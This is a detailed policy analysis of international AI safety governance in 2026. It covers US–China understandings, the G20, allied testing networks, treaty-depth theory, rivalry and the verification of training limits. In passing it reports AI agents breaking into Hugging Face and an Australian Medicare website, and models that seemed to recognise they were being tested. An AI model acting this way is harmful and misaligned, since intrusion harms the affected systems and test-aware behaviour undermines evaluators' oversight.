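| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Low | Medium: one named decision, but "human control" has no definition | None | Unknown: outsiders cannot observe it |
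| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Low | Low: no public definition of an incident | None | Low: a dialogue has begun, but the channel is not known to work |
| US–China understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Low: known mainly from one official's account | Low: two versions of different breadth | None | None known |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Low | Low: clear subjects, but no thresholds or deadlines | None: only a proposal for an institution | Low |
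| Paris Call, November 2026 | Low | Medium on evaluation, low on limits | None | Low: less than a month old |

The American and Chinese governments could act quickly. Washington stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in 2026, and Beijing has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, as Delo reports. Neither government needed an international agreement. If they agreed on a limit and each enforced it at home, it would cover most of the companies that matter.

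The United States and China are unlikely to reach such an agreement soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and that Trump is more comfortable with talks because he is confident in America's lead. If so, the talks could suffer when Chinese companies catch up, just when Washington would have the most reason to want limits on both sides.

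An incident channel is a more realistic goal, because neither country has to slow down to use it. Each benefits from a warning even if it distrusts the other on everything else. Without a treaty, the two governments could make the channel much more useful by naming an office at each end, listing a few kinds of incident that always require a call, and setting a time limit.

A channel between Washington and Beijing would still exclude other countries. If an American AI agent broke into a Kenyan hospital's computer systems, the incident would fall outside that channel but within the shared incident reporting that the Call for Control proposes. The coalitions can also build the evaluation framework and repository without American or Chinese permission, because they have institutes, researchers and some willing companies.

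The signatories also have some leverage, though most can offer only their signature and their business as customers. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, and the Netherlands, which signed both declarations, controls exports of ASML's chip-making machines. But neither declaration mentions using such leverage, and a Dutch threat to withhold machines over AI safety would be a far bigger step than signing a declaration.

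### Could the G20 bring them together?

The United States, China and several of the coalitions' main signatories all belong to the G20, a forum of the largest economies. Its leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), so the summit had produced no results as of early December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). This would be the two leaders' fourth meeting of the year and another chance to put November's military understanding in writing.

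Expectations for the wider group should be low. As host, the United States has cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and made AI one of three main themes, with an emphasis on innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). It opened a series of technology meetings in North Carolina on 1 September with Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as guests. Beforehand, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create any new bodies to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, notes that the G20 cannot compel anybody but that governments often cite the language it agrees on. Opponents of the Call for Control could therefore quote any G20 statement against new institutions.

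Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and safety, and it has proposed a technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, used to chair. The financial board coordinates national regulators and reviews how members apply its standards, but it cannot bind them. A technology board on the same model could not bind its members either, but it could still be useful because its permanent staff would compare countries' rules even in years when their leaders disagreed.

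It would also be the kind of new body that the United States opposes. The existing Financial Stability Board has already had to take up the subject. In the same week that the United States set out its position, the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and will hold the summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. Miliband, the foreign secretary, has promised to make AI central to the presidency. But *ΗΠΑ: Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ* (2026), Myportal's Greek account of a Reuters story, lists the possible British priorities as public debt, reform of the international financial system, private investment and development banks, with no mention of AI. The official who gave the list may have been describing only the financial agenda, so the omission doesn't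 show that Britain has dropped the idea.

Britain has begun to work with Norway, one of the Call's founders. On 12 November, ministers from the two countries agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* to look for ways their AI initiatives could reinforce cooperation in multilateral forums. Britain did not sign the Call at its launch, but it later joined the Paris Call, and its institute has more experience of testing frontier models than any other in the coalition. Britain could use the G20 presidency to raise incident reporting and common evaluation standards with Washington and Beijing together. Getting agreement on a new institution would be much harder, since the G20 works by consensus and the United States will still be a member.

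## Why can a small group of allies agree on more?

Because the G20 works by consensus, its statements can go no further than its most reluctant member allows. A smaller group can leave that member out, which is the simplest reason to expect allies to agree on more than the whole world can. Political scientists have debated whether this is right for about thirty years. The answer depends partly on whether all members must follow the same rule and, for AI, on how much harm developers outside the group could cause.

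### How wide membership can cost depth

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this definition, a binding treaty has no depth if it only requires states to do what they already planned.

They argue that deep agreements need strong enforcement because, as an agreement deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. With an interest rate of 5%, even the threat of a permanent suspension can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

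One way to reach a deeper agreement is therefore to admit only states that will rarely want to cheat. The members lose whatever the excluded states would have contributed, but they may gain more from the stricter rules they can then set and enforce. Downs and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why many deep agreements have few members, but wrote that "we do not know" whether states really face such a trade-off.

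Two years later, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they offered a model that does produce the trade-off. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) gives a simplified version with eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. The members vote on one policy, and the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven states join, the policy is the sixth state's preference, but if only the five most willing join, it is the third state's, and the cuts are much deeper.

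States can usually refuse to sign an AI agreement, so it is more realistic to assume that a rule needs everyone's consent than that it is decided by a vote. Suppose ten states would accept safety levels of up to 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, where a higher number means stricter testing before a company releases a model. A common rule can be no stricter than its least willing member accepts. If all ten join, they settle at 1, for a total of 10 across the group. If only the six most willing states join, they settle at 6, for a total of 36. The table gives the totals for groups of different sizes, always made up of the most willing states and counting outsiders as zero.

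| Members | Common level | Total safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Six states is the best size because the seventh would accept only a level of 4. Admitting it would add 4 to the total but lower each of the other six from 6 to 4, a combined loss of 12. A group can also be too small, since the two keenest states reach a high level but cover few developers.

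The trade-off in this example arises because the states differ, not because there are many of them. If all ten would accept 7, the whole group would reach 70 and no state would gain by excluding another. A small group of allies therefore has an advantage only if its members want similar things.

### When members can make different promises

Gilligan replied that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. In the example above, a state willing to accept 9 has no obvious reason to stop at 1 just because another state will do no more. If each of the ten states promises the level it is willing to accept, the total is 55, which is higher than any group in the table achieves.

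That sum assumes that each state's willingness doesn't depend on what the others promise. In Gilligan's more careful model of the bargaining, one state proposes a limit on pollution for each member, the others accept or refuse, and members punish anyone who cheats. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2, while a treaty among only the four reduces it to about 3.5.

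The four cleaner states also cut more when the dirtier one takes part. Together they emit about 0.8 units under the five-state treaty and about 1.5 under the narrower one. The dirtier state cuts its emissions only modestly, from 2 to 1.34, but the other four benefit, so they will accept stricter limits in return.

Gilligan acknowledges an important limitation of his model, which assumes that the treaty fails for the time being if any invited state refuses it. No state can therefore stay out and still benefit from the others' cuts, though his fifth state would be better off if it could. AI declarations have no such rule. The Call for Control went ahead without France, for example, and a government that doesn't sign can still benefit if other countries' companies become more careful.

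He also accepts that the trade-off is real when members need a single policy, as they do for a shared currency. Some AI safety work requires this kind of uniformity, such as a standard format for test results, which is useful only if everyone uses it. But institutes can run different numbers of tests and still cooperate. The institutes' network has had to do both kinds of work. Its members needed common wording for their guidance, and they left open five questions on which they could not agree. The joint tests went ahead even though members contributed very unequally.

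Promises that differ between members take more work to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* argues that a multilateral agreement is wasteful because it offers every state the same terms, however hard it is for each state to comply. Bilateral agreements can fit each pair of states better but require more negotiations. If the network's ten members relied only on bilateral agreements, they would need 45, one for each pair.

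Research on other subjects gives the trade-off mixed support. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) calls the idea "too simple and probably misleading" because an agreement can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups face the trade-off when they first negotiate a trade agreement, because their members want different things, but don't expect it in follow-up agreements.

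*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* adds that narrow agreements may be both deeper and longer-lasting, while broad ones are shallow and short-lived. AI cooperation doesn't fit this pattern well so far. The UN's scientific panel and Dialogue are broad and have a standing mandate, while the institutes' narrow network has published no new joint test since July 2025.

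The fifteen AI bodies and instruments that Guey and colleagues coded don't show a clear trade-off either. The institutes' network has the narrowest membership, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it scores 3 out of 5 for institutional machinery, the same as the UN's panel and Dialogue, which are open to all. The EU's AI Act scores 5, while a statement on AI by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, scores only 1, although BRICS also has limited membership. Narrow membership clearly doesn't guarantee a secretariat or a budget, though fifteen cases are few, and having a secretariat and a budget is not the same as depth.

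The AI Act reached its depth in a different way, because EU governments pass most such laws by a weighted majority and one reluctant country cannot block them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, France, Germany and Italy worried that the Act's rules on foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, would stifle innovation. The rules still apply in all three countries. In the ten-state example, if six votes could bind everyone, the level would be 6 and the total 60. Few governments outside the EU would let others outvote them on such a subject.

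### When the least careful developer decides

Adding up each state's safety level makes sense only if every bit of care reduces total harm. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed, work differently. Under what he called the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides. A sea wall is an example, because water comes in over its lowest section however high the rest is.

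If AI safety works like a sea wall, the six-state agreement loses its advantage. Its members are at level 6, but the least willing state is outside it. If that state keeps to level 1 on its own, the world's safety is 1, the same as under the ten-state agreement. If it does nothing without an agreement, the world's safety is 0, which is worse than under the ten-state agreement.

This calculation should include only states with companies that can build frontier models. Suppose only the state at 9, one of the states at 7 and the state at 3 have such companies. An agreement among those three would settle at 3, whereas an agreement among all ten would settle at 1. A small group can therefore still be the right choice under the weakest-link rule, but it has to include the countries where the frontier developers are, which means the United States and China before most of America's allies.

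AI safety follows this rule more closely for some dangers than for others. The rule fits the release of model weights quite well. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, and once a company has published such a model, other companies can't remove it by being careful. Protection against accidents is closer to the sum of every developer's efforts, because a developer that keeps its own agents under control prevents some break-ins even if a competitor's agents are still breaking into websites.

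Test methods are closer to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution matters. If one institute works out how to test AI agents reliably and publishes the method, everyone can use it. A small, capable group can supply such a good without China's participation. But Hirshleifer found that people are especially likely to supply too little of a best-shot good, presumably because each can wait for someone else to do it.

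He found that the problem is milder under the weakest-link rule than under an ordinary sum, because a contributor's own shortfall lowers everyone's protection and others cannot make up for it. This helps only a little with AI, since a government that cares little about safety will stay at 1 anyway. More careful governments then have less reason to remain at 6, but they have a reason to help the careless one. Raising the lowest level from 1 to 2 would double everyone's protection, and giving away good tests is a cheap way to try.

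The least careful developer may also be based in one of the allied countries. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare website, is American, but none of the agreements between the United States and its allies sets binding limits on what the company builds or releases. Under the weakest-link rule, an agreement among governments achieves little if their own companies can ignore it.

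### What allies have in common

Six states might agree on more than ten because the group is smaller, but that doesn't explain why the six should be allies. Four conditions might explain why allies can agree on more. Allies have ways to keep each other's secrets, they may have similar legal systems, several have government bodies that can test AI models, and some are close to the companies that build them.

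If secrecy arrangements matter most, the closest intelligence partners should share the most sensitive results, and countries outside those partnerships should do less. The bilateral record partly fits, since Britain and the United States jointly tested two unreleased models in 2024, and Britain and Canada plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The network fits much less well, because Singapore has helped lead all three joint exercises although it is outside the Five Eyes. Those exercises don't appear to have used unreleased models, so the members had little need for secret channels. Secrecy arrangements also only make sharing possible and don't give governments a reason to share, and decades of shared intelligence didn't prevent the September dispute over British access to new American models.

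The disagreement between the United States and the EU is strong evidence against the idea that allies agree on more because their legal systems are similar. Similar systems should make it easier to agree on binding rules, since each government would have less law to change. But in 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described the American approach to digital policy as "market-driven", the European one as "rights-driven" and the Chinese one as "state-driven". The EU was closer to China than to the United States in one respect, because both had chosen binding rules for AI companies while the United States relied mostly on voluntary commitments. The EU and China had very different purposes, though, since the EU wanted to protect people's rights and China wanted to control information.

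Legal similarity probably has little to do with the success of the institutes' network, because voluntary guidance doesn't require anyone to change the law. Among the network's members, Britain, the United States and Australia have common-law systems, in which judges' past decisions carry great weight, while France, Japan and South Korea rely more on written codes. All six agreed on testing guidance without apparent difficulty over their legal traditions.

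The existence of government testing bodies explains the network much better. A country needs staff who understand evaluations to help design one, and computers to run one. Britain and Singapore have run models in every exercise, while Kenya, which has no known computing resources for this, is not known to have run any.

Testing capacity has two weaknesses as an explanation. The American center can test models but has no recorded part in running the joint tests since the pilot, so a government must also want to take part. Capacity also doesn't explain why the members are mostly American allies, since a competent Chinese laboratory could run the same tests. Guey and colleagues classify the network as "values-gated", meaning it admits countries based on shared values. They place the OECD Principles in a separate category for bodies that admit members by capability.

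Being close to the companies should give a government better information and earlier access to models. Britain's early access to American models, through its agreements with developers, supports this. But it can also make a government less willing to regulate the companies, which may well hinder agreement on rules. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes new global bodies to govern AI, while the EU, which has few, has written the strictest law.

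The same countries tend to meet several of these conditions, so the conditions' effects are hard to separate using only a handful of agreements. Testing capacity best explains the joint tests, and secrecy arrangements help explain some of the bilateral work. None of the four conditions explains why the United States and the EU disagree over regulation.

### Do allies only choose easier subjects?

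Allies may agree on more simply because they choose subjects that are easy to agree on. In February 2026, the American center and the EU's AI Office were among the network members that agreed on eight points about how to evaluate AI. Yet the US and the EU still disagree about whether the law should require companies to carry out evaluations. The two partners' trust in each other and their testing bodies were the same in both cases, so the subject is the most likely explanation for the difference.

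Downs and colleagues illustrate this problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board cuts one district's rehearsals by 75%. A board member then counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district with no cuts, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, but the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they promise, so we can learn little from a record of kept promises unless we know how hard the promises were to keep.

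Gilligan uses the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example of a treaty that started with wide membership and faced no visible trade-off between breadth and depth. But Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the treaty mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, the Protocol was broad partly because it was shallow, and it is weak evidence that a broad treaty can also be deep.

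Agreeing to read test transcripts and keep some questions unseen until the final score required little of the members of the institutes' network, because a competent institute would probably do both anyway. The network made more difference to the joint tests. Without it, Singapore would have found it much harder to have government teams from Canada and Kenya check answers in Cantonese and Kiswahili. Even so, no member had to pass a law or delay a model's release.

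Comparing groups on the same subject is fairer than comparing their overall records. On test methods, the allies' guidance and joint exercises go well beyond the shared tools and benchmarks from the New Delhi summit, so an easier choice of subject cannot explain the allies' lead.

On harder subjects, the allies are not nearly as far ahead of the global layer. No group in either layer has published the risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. Outside EU law, no binding rule in force in either layer requires a government or a developer to report a serious AI incident abroad. The objection is therefore right about restraint and reporting but wrong about test methods.

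The difficulty of enforcement may explain why trust alone has not taken the allies further. A rule that forced a company to delay a profitable model would give its government a strong reason to cheat, so the other members would need a credible way to punish it. They could withhold trade benefits or intelligence, but this would hurt both sides, and Britain seems unlikely to suspend intelligence cooperation over an untested chatbot. So far the clearest threat has been against enforcement, when President Trump objected to the EU's fine on Google. Europe's dependence on the United States may therefore make strict rules harder to enforce.

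## Why has the global layer stayed thin?

American opposition is the most obvious reason global agreements on AI safety require so little of states, but governments also promised very little at Bletchley, where the United States participated willingly. China's policy, its rivalry with the United States, the priorities of developing countries and the difficulty of verification may also have contributed.

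### How American policy changed

In 2023 and 2024 the Biden administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and hosted the first meeting of the institutes' network. Policy changed soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to GZERO Media (2025). The United States then refused to sign the closing statement.

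SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports that American officials "expressed reservations" about the Paris statement, which called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and "sustainable for people and the planet". Vance came closest to a fuller explanation when he warned about excessive regulation in a speech that also criticised the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. But the statement imposed no regulations, so his warning explains the administration's general attitude better than it explains the refusal to sign.

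The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported cooperation among like-minded nations but said that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center noted that this differed in tone from the earlier American position. In a statement to the UN's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

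Trump put it more strongly at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change.

The administration acknowledges some dangers. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He said the administration had not made a final decision. That same week Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government their models before release. At the Shenzhen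 summit in November he again opposed global regulation but said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The administration's argument

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) made the fullest case against global governance. He argued that AI policy "must be local" because it should serve particular people with particular needs. He said international agreements either are purely symbolic or deprive countries of their self-determination.

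He also argued that centralised control is itself dangerous, because a government or bureaucracy that controls AI in the name of safety could use it for tyranny. He considered too much caution harmful as well, and gave the example of nuclear power, which he thought could have brought abundance if fear had not led countries to abandon it. He said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

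He offered American technology instead. Countries could buy American chips and models, run them within their own borders and adapt them to their own languages. Several American agencies would help with financing, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers.

The Action Plan's worry about Chinese influence has some basis. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how Chinese companies and officials pushed standards through the ITU and then used them against foreign companies in China. But it presents such misuse as the exception and says that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

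Kratsios is also right that many global texts are mostly symbolic. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration at the summit where he spoke, presumably because it demanded so little. His case is weakest on harm that crosses borders. Whatever local law Australia passed, an American company's agent could still have got into its Medicare website. The UN bodies he criticised also have no power to regulate anyone. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that regulation stays with sovereign states.

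American policy is probably the main reason the global layer has not deepened since early 2025, though it cannot explain the weak promises of 2023. The General Assembly still appointed its scientific panel over American objections, but a limit on frontier models would need American support much more than a panel does, since most of the companies concerned are American. Axios (2025) pointed out that after an AI disaster the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to respond.

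### What China supports, and what it has offered

China's public position is nearly the opposite. At the same Security Council meeting in 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu backed a central role for the UN, NBC News reported. In July 2026 Xi called for shared rules and technical standards and said no single country should dominate AI. Chinese officials have repeatedly objected to exclusive groups of countries, most recently to Pax Silica.

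The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes this case at greater length. Most of its contributors came from Chinese institutes and companies, though a Cambridge researcher co-led the work and it is not a Chinese government document. The paper argues that AI's risks cross borders and no country can contain them alone, so it proposes a system centred on the UN. It also argues that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation.

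The World Internet Conference cites a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as evidence of growing danger. The figures come from an OECD database that relies on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so some of the increase probably reflects the growing number of journalists writing about AI.

China also has binding rules at home. Its 2023 measures on generative AI and its 2025 measures on labelling AI-made content require companies to assess and mark what their systems produce. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under the industry ministry. Beijing is willing to restrict its own companies, but that doesn't mean it would let foreigners check the restrictions.

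China's record on inspection and limits is sparse. Neither its understandings with Washington nor WAICO's planned work is known to include them. When Xi called in Shenzhen for human control of AI, the foreign ministry's account described no mechanism for achieving it, EconoTimes noted. China has not said in any of these statements whether it would admit foreign inspectors to a data centre or cap the size of a training run.

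That doesn't show that China would refuse. Governments often keep such offers for private negotiations, and China already accepts international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has also signed more of the recent global texts than the United States has, so it is odd to blame Beijing for their weakness. A sceptic could answer that China risks nothing by supporting strong global governance while Washington is certain to block it. Nobody can tell which view is right until an American government proposes a specific inspection and China has to respond, so China's position is an unproven explanation for the thin global layer.

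### Rivalry

Each government also has a reason, largely unrelated to its views on the UN, to avoid restraint. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to slow down their AI companies. Each gets 3 points a month if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Racing earns each government more points whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

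American leaders talk as if they were in this position. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before his UN speech, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has also argued that the United States must not fall behind. The points in the example are invented, though, and a government that feared losing control of its own AI would give racing fewer points.

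Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. Guterres made this point to the General Assembly when he called for American–Chinese talks like those of the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive.

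Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical AI safety work have the same advantage. For each of four areas, they judged how far cooperation risked making AI more capable everywhere, helping a rival catch up, revealing other secrets such as weaknesses in a power grid, or giving a rival an opening for sabotage.

| Area of work | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of other secrets | Opening for sabotage |
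|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as incident standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

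Protocols are the safest to cooperate on because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. For example, American and Chinese officials could agree on a definition of an AI incident without explaining how any model works.

Evaluations are riskier because the techniques used to draw out a model's full abilities can also improve the model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Testing whether a model can help build biological weapons also requires expert knowledge that a government would not want to give a rival. Tests for false or biased answers involve much less sensitive information, so rivals could share them.

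A shared computing cluster is riskier still, since a rival could use it for military research or hide a backdoor in the software. Verification methods carry some of the same risk, but researchers could develop them in public and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover technical risks, not politics, but they fit the pattern of the two layers fairly well. Most of the allied institutes' joint work has been on evaluations, which are harder to share with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues also found that academics are far less divided than governments. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

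But the ratings also suggest that rivalry is not a complete explanation. If protocols are as safe as the ratings indicate, the United States and China could have agreed years ago on what counts as an incident, yet by early December 2026 they had published no such definition.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to the idea of a two-country AI race. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. He expected the documents to diverge along political lines but found similar priorities. On transparency, for instance, Asia-Pacific economies stress that officials should keep authority over decisions, while Southeast Asian governments want citizens to know when AI affects them. Turbov considers these different routes to the same goal of letting people examine and contest an AI system's decisions.

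His finding is good evidence that rivalry has not stopped governments from agreeing on ordinary AI policy. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because a government can pursue the shared priorities he lists, including accountability, data protection, jobs and health, without holding back its most capable models. Rivalry therefore remains a strong explanation for the lack of limits and of shared sensitive tests, but it doesn't explain the lack of simple protocols well.

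### What developing countries want

Many governments have no frontier developer to restrain and worry more about missing out on AI's benefits. In September 2025, India told the Security Council that countries should deploy AI so that its benefits are "accessible to all" (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists digital inequality among the main concerns Council members raised that day.

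African governments have also asked for a say in writing the rules. In 2022 an African Union declaration demanded that Africans set out their own ethics, policies and accountability frameworks for AI. Two years later the Union called for global mechanisms to "reflect the perspectives of the Global South", as Turbov reports.

These priorities are reasonable, because a country where hospitals lack reliable power and few people can maintain software will gain little from a rule on training runs that only a dozen companies could attempt. Kratsios identified a lack of money and technical skill as the extra barriers developing countries face, and WAICO plans to address much the same needs. The United States and China disagree about global governance, but they are competing to offer these countries similar help.

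The priorities have clearly affected what global texts say, especially the New Delhi declaration. But governments can still add a strict section on safety to a text that has a long one on skills. India's statement also called for governance and standards that address risks, and Kenya and South Africa backed the Call for Control.

Access and safety can also be the same problem. In the institutes' language tests, for example, safeguards against jailbreaking were weak in Kiswahili. Kenyans need both cheaper access to the model and better safeguards in a language they speak.

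This is the weakest of the five explanations for the absence of limits. Developing countries could not stop the United States and China from agreeing to restrain their own companies. Their priorities explain what the declarations cover much better than why the declarations require so little.

### What would inspectors have to check?

A government that distrusts a rival will accept a limit only if it can tell whether the rival is complying. In the example of the two rivals, suppose both agree to slow down for a year. A government that keeps its word gets 36 points. One that cheats gets 4 points a month until its rival finds out, then 1 point a month because both are racing again. If inspectors catch the cheater after four months, it ends the year with 24 points. It comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than eight months.

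With AI, inspectors might need to be much faster than that. A company that secretly trained a far better model in two months could keep its lead for years, even after its rival started racing again.

Inspectors would have to check different things for different promises. Suppose governments agree that no company may train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until it has passed a safety test. They would need to know where the advanced chips are, how much computing each training run used, and whether the company tested the same model that it later released. Inspectors would also need some assurance that nobody was training another model in secret.

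A training run this large is fairly hard to hide. By a rough calculation, about 29,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. They would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a small town, so the data centre would show up in power records and satellite images. But a company could spread the work over many smaller sites, and better training methods could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

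Even an accurate count of the chips wouldn't show whether they were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described proposals for secure devices that would record how chips are used, but called the devices' development "nascent." The devices would have to withstand tampering by the government they were monitoring.

They distinguish verification from evaluation. An evaluator tries to discover something new about a model, whereas a verifier only confirms or refutes a claim, such as that a company trained the model on a particular dataset. A verifier therefore needs to learn much less, which makes verification easier for a rival to accept. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limits what observers can learn, by letting foreign aircraft photograph a country's territory only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution.

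The table below draws on their survey of methods. The last column is a judgement about what an outside inspector could do by late 2026.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Can an outsider check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| A country has a certain number of advanced chips | Sales records, spot checks of shipments, visits to data centres | Partly, though smuggled chips could escape the count |
| A training run stayed below a limit | Company logs, secure devices on the chips | Not reliably without the company's cooperation |
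| A company trained a model on the data it declared | Audits whose results others can confirm mathematically | Only in research so far |
| A released model helps with a dangerous task | Ordinary tests | Yes, if the model fails the test |
| A model can never do something dangerous | Mathematical proof | No, existing proofs cannot handle large language models |
| A company has no secret, more capable model | Inspections, staff who report wrongdoing | No |

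Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because some models in the institutes' exercises seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Inspections can also leak secrets. A visitor who counts chips in a data centre will also see its security systems, so a government may reasonably refuse entry.

The difficulty of verification is an obstacle to limits on training, but it cannot explain why the existing agreements are so vague. Governments could promise to report a serious incident within three days, and the victims would often eventually find out whether a government had kept its promise. A public deadline for publishing risk thresholds would not require inspectors.

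Methods for checking compliance are also weak partly because governments have shown little demand for better ones. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which helped them settle how to check the limit. They developed the method together because by then both governments wanted the treaty to work.

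### If Washington changed its mind

A president who supported global governance could quickly remove some obstacles. The United States could stop opposing new bodies in the G20, support the UN panel and sign the Call for Control. It could also ask its testing center to share more evidence with the panel's scientists. Before such a president takes office, the Democrats who will control Congress could try to pass a bill requiring companies to report incidents. But Trump could veto it, and Congress cannot make him sign an international agreement.

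The rivalry between the United States and China would continue even under a more cooperative American president. Biden signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed with Xi that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but his administration tightened controls on chip exports to China. A more cooperative president would probably tighten them too, and would want to know that China was slowing down before asking American companies to slow down.

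An American proposal for inspections would force China to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer, a choice it has so far avoided. Developing countries would still want computing power and training, but richer governments could meet many of those demands by paying for access in the same agreement, without weakening a safety rule.

Verification would take the longest to solve, because tamper-proof devices for monitoring chips would still have to be developed even if an American president were willing to sign a declaration. That work could start before the politics change, and American and Chinese researchers could do much of it openly.

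## Does the allied layer help or hinder a global agreement?

Allied work on testing has so far done little to help or hinder a global agreement. Chip controls have probably made an agreement harder to reach, because they give China a reason to distrust the governments it would have to sign with.

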